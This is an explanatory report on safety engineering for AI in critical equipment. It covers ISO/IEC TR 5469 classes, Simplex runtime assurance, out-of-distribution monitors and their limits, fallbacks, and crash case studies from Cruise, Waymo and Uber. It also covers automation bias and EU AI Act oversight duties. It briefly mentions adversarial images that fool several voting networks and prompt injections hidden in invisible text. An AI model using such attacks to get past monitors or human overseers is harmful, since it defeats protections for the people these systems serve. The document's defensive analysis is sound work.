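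In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety-critical equipment. India adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI partly by whether engineers have methods for making it meet safety standards. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II technology, but engineers can identify extra methods, such as further testing, to cover the rest. No known methods are enough for Class III. A single model can contain several classes. The program library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

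The other part of the classification is the usage level, which describes how close the AI is to the safety function. Applied to a plant's emergency shutdown, the levels look roughly like this:

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, with automated decisions | A model that decides when to close the valves |
| A2 | Inside the system, without automated decisions | A model that diagnoses faults in the shutdown hardware |
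| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that helps engineers write the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps engineers write a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model whose advice makes shutdowns more or less frequent |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model that forecasts electricity use on a separate computer |

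TR 5469 records that, when it was published, no suitable methods were known for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D, ordinary risk reduction is enough for every class, and the model may keep learning while in use. As a technical report, TR 5469 cannot ban a Class III model at level A1, but a deployer who uses one there has no recognised way to show that it is safe. An image classifier that an attacker can reach seems unlikely to qualify as Class II, because nobody has a method for making it withstand attack. A similar classifier inside a sealed machine, where it always views the same few parts under the same lamp, has a better chance of qualifying.

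Levels C and D can be difficult to tell apart. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the leak rate and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, run by conventional logic, closes the valves when the gas reaches about 4 percent in air, the concentration at which it can burn.

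Flehmig and colleagues put their models at level D because the shutdown works without them. Level C seems the better fit, since the models are meant to help operators avoid shutdowns and TR 5469's example of level C is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The difference matters formally, because a Class III model is acceptable at D but has no recognised route at C. The physical arrangement is sensible at either level, as the valves still close at the same concentration if the forecast is wrong. The models would also need new data before use on a ship, because the researchers had to train and test them on measurements from an open-ended rectangular channel.

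ISO and IEC are working on a successor, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI. TS 22440 has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*, from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part as a set of requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, and Flehmig and colleagues still listed the specification as a committee draft that October. Until it is finished, deployers can classify their systems but have no agreed requirements for Class II.

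### Industrial control systems

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false information.

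The guidance allows smaller predictive models to do more. Some local controllers already run them to detect anomalies or help keep a process in a known safe state. Further from the machinery, models can predict when equipment will need maintenance or recommend actions to an operator. Language models typically belong in the business network, where they can perhaps work on data exported from the plant.

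CISA and its partners also want operators to check whether an established technology would do the job before they turn to AI. If they do buy AI, they should secure the right to switch off its features and ask whether it can run without a constant connection to the vendor. These terms are useful in a contract because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and a plant can hardly limit the role of a model it cannot turn off.

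The agencies illustrate the assessment with an invented plant that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The model only advises the people who schedule repairs. The one risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. A real assessment should also consider the risk that a generator fails without warning, especially if the plant has cut back routine inspections because it has the model.

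### Writing an operating domain

A deployer can also limit the model by restricting where and when it works. ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated road vehicles, groups the conditions of an operating domain into scenery, such as the type of road, environmental conditions, such as rain, and dynamic elements, such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Each condition needs a limit that someone can measure. "Good weather" is too vague to enforce, but a maximum rainfall per hour is not. Part of the domain for an automated delivery van might read as follows:

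| Condition | Limit | How the van checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Listed streets with a speed limit of 30 mph or less | Satellite position and a map |
| Time | Sunrise to sunset | Clock |
| Rain | Below 5 mm an hour | Rain sensor |
| Fog | Visibility above 150 metres | Model that analyses camera images |
| Road works | None on the route | Model that analyses camera images |

The checks on roads, time and rain need no machine learning, although their instruments can still fail. The van relies on learned detectors for fog and road works, and these have the same weaknesses as the model they are supposed to protect. The National Academies warn that a domain detector built on machine learning will make errors that could threaten the safety of the whole system. Fog that impairs the driving model may also impair the fog detector, and the van would then keep driving in conditions that its developers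 had ruled out.

Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by using a different instrument. Airports measure visibility with optical sensors, and a van could carry a small one. The operator could also remove streets from the list each morning using the city's records of planned road works. Those records would not include an emergency repair to a water main, so the van would still need a detector, but it would depend on it less often.

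If developers have no alternative to a learned detector, the National Academies advise them to collect examples of every way the system could leave its domain. The developers then train the detector to recognise the domain's boundary and set it to catch essentially all departures at a tolerable rate of false alarms. A separate team should collect the test data. This approach assumes that the examples cover every important kind of departure, which nobody can check before deployment.

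A model can fail even on inputs inside its domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects traffic signs for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may not have learned it from the few training images that contain it. The model may also not have learned some other European sign, because the training settings that gave the best overall score happened to produce a model that misses it. A domain detector would not flag either European sign.

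Operators and regulators can both narrow a domain after an incident. A limit on where the vehicles may go, such as a ban on freeways, is easy to enforce because checking it requires only a map.

### Letting a simple controller take over

Some systems need the model in control for most of the time. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design for this called Simplex, which pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. In aviation the general approach is known as runtime assurance, and ASTM F3269 is an industry standard practice for applying it to aircraft. It works like this:

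1. The complex controller, which may contain a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out every state the aircraft could reach before the next check, allowing for delays, wind and sensor error.
3. If the simple controller could recover from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, a switch gives control to the simple controller, which brings the aircraft to a safe state.

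Written as a condition, the complex controller keeps control only while

Reach(x, u, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, u is the proposed action and T is the time until the next check. Reach is the set of states that could follow, and R is the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. The system has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

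Suppose that an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second towards a line it must not cross. The monitor and the switch take half a second, and the brakes reduce the speed by 2 metres per second every second. The aircraft then needs this much room to stop:

10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 30 metres

On a wet surface that halved the braking, the aircraft would need 55 metres to stop. A monitor that assumed a dry surface would switch 30 metres before the line, and the aircraft would stop 25 metres past it even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes had all worked as designed.

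*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) describes a demonstration in which a neural network guided a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The researchers surrounded the network with an architecture based on the ASTM practice, with several kinds of monitor, and generated the most critical components from formal specifications. The architecture kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can stop. The same network guiding a landing would need a fallback that could keep the aircraft flying.

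The design is attractive because engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, but not the network. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe this as taking the AI component off the safety-critical path. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still put a Simplex layer at the base of their research agenda for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

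### What has to be true for it to work

The design helps only if a safe state exists and the simple controller can reach it in time. TR 5469 points out that a moving system may enter a dangerous state after the switch because of its momentum. Designers therefore have to leave a margin, but if the margin is too large, the simple controller takes over so often that the operator gets little benefit from the model and may be tempted to loosen the threshold.

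The monitor also needs information that does not come from the model. In the taxiing example, satellite navigation can show how far the aircraft is from the line. If the monitor used the network's estimate of the distance, one bad image could make both of them fail. This requirement is a serious obstacle in road driving. A monitor can check that a car keeps its distance from every object the network has detected, but it can't check the distance to a child the network has missed. Doing so would require a second way to detect children, and nobody has a simple, verified one.

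Rueß and Burton conclude that such methods suit only a rather small class of systems, namely conventional automation with some learned capabilities added. They are right about perception in open surroundings, but the methods remain useful where the danger has a clear physical description, such as a turbine's speed or a drone's height above the ground.

Some designers limit the model's output instead of replacing the model, which engineers call a safety cage. In an insulin pump, for example, a model could recommend each dose while ordinary software enforces a maximum. The maximum must allow the largest dose the patient might need, so a smaller dose that is wrong at that moment still gets through. The maximum also doesn't protect a patient who receives too little insulin. Tighter limits would catch more errors, but TR 5469 warns that if they are too tight, they determine the output and the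 model adds little.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When developers can't define the danger by a physical limit, they try to detect inputs unlike the model's training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The software that does this is one kind of runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model during use and triggers the fallback.

A monitor can examine the input, the activity inside the network or the output. Checking that each number in the input lies within its usual range is easy but rarely works for images, because a strange picture can consist entirely of ordinary pixel values. More elaborate monitors measure how far the network's internal description of an image is from its descriptions of the training images. Others treat disagreement among several networks, or low confidence from the model itself, as a warning. However, TR 5469 cautions that classifiers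 often give wrong answers with high confidence.

The National Academies attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a network learned to tell cars from lorries by their shape, its internal description may leave out colour or surface texture. If so, a monitor that relied on that description would not flag a new kind of vehicle that differs mainly in colour or texture.

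Researchers often rate these monitors by the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher strangeness score than a familiar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the better methods for networks already trained on ImageNet scored roughly 95 percent on unfamiliar images that were plainly different from the training classes, but closer to 80 percent on those that resembled them. The lower figure is more worrying for safety because a novel object on a road usually has a lot in common with familiar ones.

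Even a much better monitor would struggle with rare events. Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs but also raises an alarm for 5 percent of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar inputs | 999,900 | 49,995 |

There are about 526 false alarms for every true one. To reduce that to one, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 10,500 without missing any more unfamiliar inputs.

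A vehicle's software might react only after three successive images have set off the monitor. If the errors in those images were independent, there would be about 1.5 false alarms for each true one, and the monitor would still catch 86 percent of unfamiliar objects that stayed in view. But successive images are very similar. An odd shadow that triggers a false alarm in one image will probably do so in the next two, so the real improvement would be smaller.

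Detecting unfamiliar inputs also has a mathematical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that an algorithm trained only on familiar data cannot always approach the best possible detector, even as its data grow. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. A blurred shape might be an ordinary cyclist or something new, and the best place to draw the line depends on how common new things are. The training data contain no information about that, however many examples the developer collects.

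Fang and colleagues' result rules out a monitor that detects every kind of novelty, but they also proved that detection is learnable under some more restrictive conditions, so monitors can still be useful. A developer has to specify which kinds of novelty a monitor is meant to catch, such as smoke, snow on the lens or animals on the road, and test it on those.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a runtime monitor as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. The paper argues that even if the AI component fails silently, the monitor will detect the failure and trigger the safe state. This is a reasonable way to organise the evidence, but it makes the safety case depend on the monitor's detection rate. For unfamiliar inputs, developers can measure that rate only on the kinds they have thought of.

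### Stopping, slowing down and handing over

The system's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm. A driverless vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped in a safe place. Other machines have equivalent fallbacks, and the right one depends on the situation.

| Response | Suitable when | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|
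| Stop | Standing still is safe, as for most factory robots | Stopping is itself dangerous, as on a railway crossing or in flight |
| Degraded operation | A slower or simpler mode is safe for long enough | Whatever disturbed the model also affects the simpler mode |
| Handover | A person has the time, information and skill to take over | The danger develops faster than a person can react |

Stopping is the easiest response to verify, and on a factory floor it may only require cutting the power. A ventilator can't simply stop, because it has to keep the patient breathing. If the model that adjusts it becomes unreliable, the machine can return to fixed settings a clinician chose earlier. Those settings may not suit the patient as well, but they are predictable and staff know how to work with them. For a model that marks suspicious areas on X-rays, the fallback can be as simple as sending the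 unmarked image to a radiologist, provided the hospital still has enough radiologists.

In defence, the choice of fallback may depend on what the enemy is doing. A reconnaissance drone that loses contact with its operator might fly home by satellite navigation. But an enemy who jams the radio link can often jam the satellite signal too, so the drone also needs a fallback that uses neither, perhaps flying a compass course away from the fighting. An armed drone's fallback should at least include holding fire.

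Degraded operation makes frequent false alarms more tolerable, because the response can match the strength of the evidence. The National Academies give the example of a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down as it approaches, which may give the vision system a better view, and leave a wide margin if the object looks capable of moving. If the alarm is false, slowing down delays the vehicle by a few seconds but avoids the emergency stop that may cause a rear-end collision.

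Handover requires a person who is ready to take control, which is often unrealistic. Rueß and Burton note, for example, that an automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any human could.

### Cruise, October 2023

A fallback can injure people if it starts in the wrong circumstances. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. As a fallback, it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries.

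Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, pulling over is sensible, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The woman's lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software did not classify or track her as a pedestrian after the impact.

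The software chose its fallback using perception that had just failed. A human driver who had hit someone and lost sight of them would get out and look before moving the car. A similar rule would keep the car still after any collision with a person until someone confirmed that the area around and beneath it was clear. Some cars would then block a lane, which is acceptable in such rare cases. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one.

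### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo had almost the opposite problem two years later, when its cars stood still when they should have moved. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

According to Waymo, its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the fleet got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

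This can happen quickly. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars that each need help once every five hours. Ten staff who can each answer 30 requests an hour can easily handle the resulting 100 requests an hour. In a power cut, each car might need help after every 15 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 300 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer about once every 100 minutes. It drives for 15 of those minutes and waits for the other 85.

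Each stop was cautious on its own, and a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have found nothing wrong. The fallback failed because every car needed help from the same small group of people at the same time. Waymo responded by giving its software information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed with fewer confirmations. This reduces the load on staff but relies more on the model's judgement at junctions without working lights. A fleet operator could also take cars off the road as soon as requests start to build up. In either case, the operator should test the fallback with the whole fleet using it at once.

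### When safeguards fail together

The power cut is an example of a common-cause failure, and such failures can undo much of the benefit of having several safeguards. Suppose that a vehicle has two sensors and that each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million times. Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both:

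0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

The pair then misses an obstacle about 50 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Adding a third sensor with the same vulnerability would hardly help, because the shared cause would make it fail too.

Sensors of different types share fewer causes of failure than sensors of the same type, but they still share some. Thick fog degrades both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Mud can cover neighbouring sensors, and a fault in the power supply or the clock can affect all of them. If a single model combines their signals, an error in that model affects everything downstream. Fog affects radar much less than cameras, so adding radar to a camera is more useful than adding a second camera, provided that the software does not discard the radar's detections whenever the camera shows nothing.

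Using several models raises the same difficulty. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that an image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different design or different training examples. Three networks that vote may therefore all give the same wrong answer to an attacker's image. TR 5469 recommends making redundant models differ in as many respects as possible, including their development teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware. These differences should reduce shared accidental failures, but they offer much less assurance against someone looking for an input that defeats all the models.

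In Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen system, the forecasting models and the emergency shutdown can also fail from the same cause, because both can use the same gas sensors. If a sensor wrongly reads zero, the forecast will show no danger and the shutdown may not trigger. The AI does not make the shutdown any worse, since the sensor would have failed without it. But an operator may mistake a reassuring forecast and a reassuring sensor reading for independent evidence when both come from the same faulty sensor. A second gas detector of a different type, wired only to the shutdown, would remove this shared cause of failure.

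## Putting a person in charge of catching errors

Deployers often rely on a person to catch the errors that a monitor misses. For example, a radiologist confirms what a model has found in a scan, or a driver watches the road while software steers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, someone who is present but catches nothing provides no oversight. They say the person needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do it. A person without that control is responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

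### What each role demands

An overseer can have several quite different jobs:

| Role | What the person must see | What the person must know | Time the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | The original evidence, such as the scan, as well as the model's answer | How to reach an answer without the model | Enough to examine every case |
| Supervising and intervening | The surroundings and the system's behaviour, continuously | What normal operation looks like and where the system tends to fail | Enough to notice a problem unprompted and act before harm occurs |
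| Taking over on request | A clear warning, then the situation behind it | How to do the whole task by hand | Enough to drop another activity, understand the situation and act |
| Assisting remotely | Live images and sensor data, with little delay | Local rules and the vehicle's abilities | Enough to answer while the vehicle waits somewhere safe |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person whose approval is required for every decision can still provide no oversight, as when a clinician signs hundreds of reports without examining them. A supervisor who steps in only occasionally may protect patients better, if that supervisor can really monitor the system. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about control rooms. If the alarms are so much better than the operator that a rational operator always obeys them, the operator contributes nothing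 to the outcome.

What the person sees is especially important when someone attacks the model. The small changes in an adversarial image usually leave it looking normal to people, so a person who looks at the picture has a good chance of noticing that the model is wrong, but has no chance if shown only the model's answer. In a prompt injection, the attacker may hide the instructions in invisible text, which a person can't detect by looking at the page.

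Oversight can also happen after a decision has been made. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a model looks for bleeding in head scans. Emergency clinicians check its findings on the spot, a senior radiologist audits past diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the model's performance. The audit comes too late for a patient who has already gone home, but it can reveal a pattern that no clinician would notice in a single scan.

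### Taking over a car

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film but may ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 85 metres. The means in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

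The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses data from the same collection of studies, but each data point is the mean for a whole experimental condition, which hides the slow individuals. Liang and colleagues report that a sizeable minority of drivers take much longer than average. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A driver two standard deviations slower would need 8 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels 250 metres.

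Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, so simulator results may not transfer directly to real cars. But a fast response is not necessarily a good one, because drivers with very little time tend to overreact. Response time is also measured only up to the driver's first input, so it doesn't show whether they have the car under control.

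Giving drivers more warning improves takeovers up to a point, but they may treat a request that comes far too early as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer. This is sensible for foreseeable events, such as the end of a motorway, but it doesn't help when the model misclassifies a pedestrian, because the car makes no request if it has not detected a problem.

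### Following the model into a mistake

People who check a model's work tend to accept its answer even when the evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

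| Readers' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compares good advice with bad advice, so it cannot show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have rated correctly with no advice. The suggestions were also wrong 30 percent of the time, more often than those of a product a hospital would buy. Still, even the very experienced readers got more than half of the 12 cases wrong.

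Experience gave better protection against automation bias in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a larger study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI assistance.

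Changing an answer after seeing an AI's output is not always a sign of bias. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists revised their ratings of mammograms. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. But when only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A model can therefore make radiologists more certain without leading them to re-examine the image.

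In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether the human reader and the AI will catch each other's errors. They also warn of a bias that leads people to reject correct output because it comes from a machine.

An invented example shows how much automation bias can cost. Suppose a model misses 2 percent of cancers, and that radiologists who read those same scans without the model would catch half of them. If the model's answer had no influence on the radiologists, the two together would miss 1 percent. Now suppose that once the model has said "clear", the radiologists look less carefully and catch only a fifth. The two together then miss 1.6 percent. Suppose too that radiologists working alone miss 1.5 percent of all cancers. Out of 10,000 cancers:

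| Arrangement | Missed |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 200 |
| Radiologist alone | 150 |
| Both, if the model does not influence the radiologist | 100 |
| Both, with automation bias | 160 |

The biased pair does better than the model alone but worse than the radiologist alone. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that the radiologist accepts every correct warning.

A hospital can recover much of the loss by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the model's. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three uses of AI in screening: as an independent reader replacing one of two radiologists, as a tool that sorts scans by risk, and as an assistant that advises while the radiologist reads. The model's errors are most likely to be separate from the radiologist's when it is an independent reader. The assistant interacts with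 the radiologist most, so it has the greatest need for testing with real readers before it is used.

### When assistance helps, and what it does to skill

Colonoscopy provides some of the best evidence that a clinician with AI can outperform a clinician without it. The software marks possible growths in the video from inside the bowel for the doctor to examine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. The gap was smaller for advanced growths, which doctors found in 12.7 percent of examinations with AI and 11.5 percent without.

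The software may help partly because the doctor still inspects the whole bowel, so it mostly adds places to look. But at Zhou's own hospital, the detection rate was 40.1 percent with AI and 41.8 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the unit stopped using the system. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections reduce deaths from cancer.

Regular assistance might also weaken the skill that doctors need when the software fails. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at 19 experienced endoscopists in four centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the 795 examinations they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without it in the three months after.

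Zhou points out that the study was observational, that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what the doctors find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

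A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
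| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The trial is better evidence than the Polish study because it followed the same doctors through planned phases, but it was small, and its margin of error for the experienced group includes a possible fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent.

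The two studies do not settle whether doctors lose skill when they work with AI. A hospital whose fallback is a doctor working without AI should therefore keep checking that its doctors can still do the job that way. Scheduling some examinations without AI would give them practice and provide the data for those checks.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

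| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 seconds | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 seconds | The software determines that a collision is imminent but holds back the brakes |
| About 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez begins to steer |

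The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not anticipate pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

When the software did recognise the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against a false alarm and give the operator time to act. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the crash, which was by then unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might have interfered with the test equipment.

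This design left Vasquez as the last safeguard. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on a second phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But that driver would have had to act without any prompt, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop.

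The NTSB described Vasquez's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying close attention to a system that seldom fails. It reviewed the research and found that people get worse at noticing failures as these become rarer. Improving the software can therefore make the operator less effective. Uber had made the job harder about five months before the crash by removing the second operator from each car. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage.

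The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Before it resumed testing, Uber put a second operator back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

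Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the court that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car.

### What Article 14 requires

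The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
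- stop the system

Article 26 adds a duty for deployers, who must give the job to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

The oversight measures listed in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not require a person to approve every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* contrasts Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which concerns whether a person took part in the decision. Under Article 14, a person must actually be able to oversee the system, so a clinician's signature on each report would not be enough.

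It is difficult to prove that an overseer can catch errors. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that regulators are poorly placed to verify this kind of capability. The duty to stay alert to automation bias is especially hard to meet, because people who follow bad advice usually don't notice they are doing so.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions that a deployer can answer, such as how often staff monitor the system, how it alerts them, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers can correct outputs outside a few predefined situations. The questions concern hiring software, but a hospital could use most of them unchanged.

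An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave deployers more time to prepare for these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026 under the original Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU product safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

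### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he compared what 41 policy documents require of people with the evidence on what people can do. London police officers who checked facial recognition matches judged the matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override software recommendations to release defendants, which has increased detention. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training people does not eliminate automation bias.

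Green argues that a rule that assumes human oversight is effective makes a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can use this untested safeguard to justify adopting a tool that it would never allow to run alone. Vendors can promote the algorithm as better than human judgement while citing human judgement as the protection against its errors. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who used the tool, not on the managers who bought it.

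One reply is that Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and welfare, where the right answer may be disputed or never known. By contrast, a biopsy shows whether an endoscopist was right, so hospitals can measure oversight and improve it. In the colonoscopy trials, people and software also did better together. Green accepts that some oversight works, citing child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He considers it an open question how much oversight can be improved.

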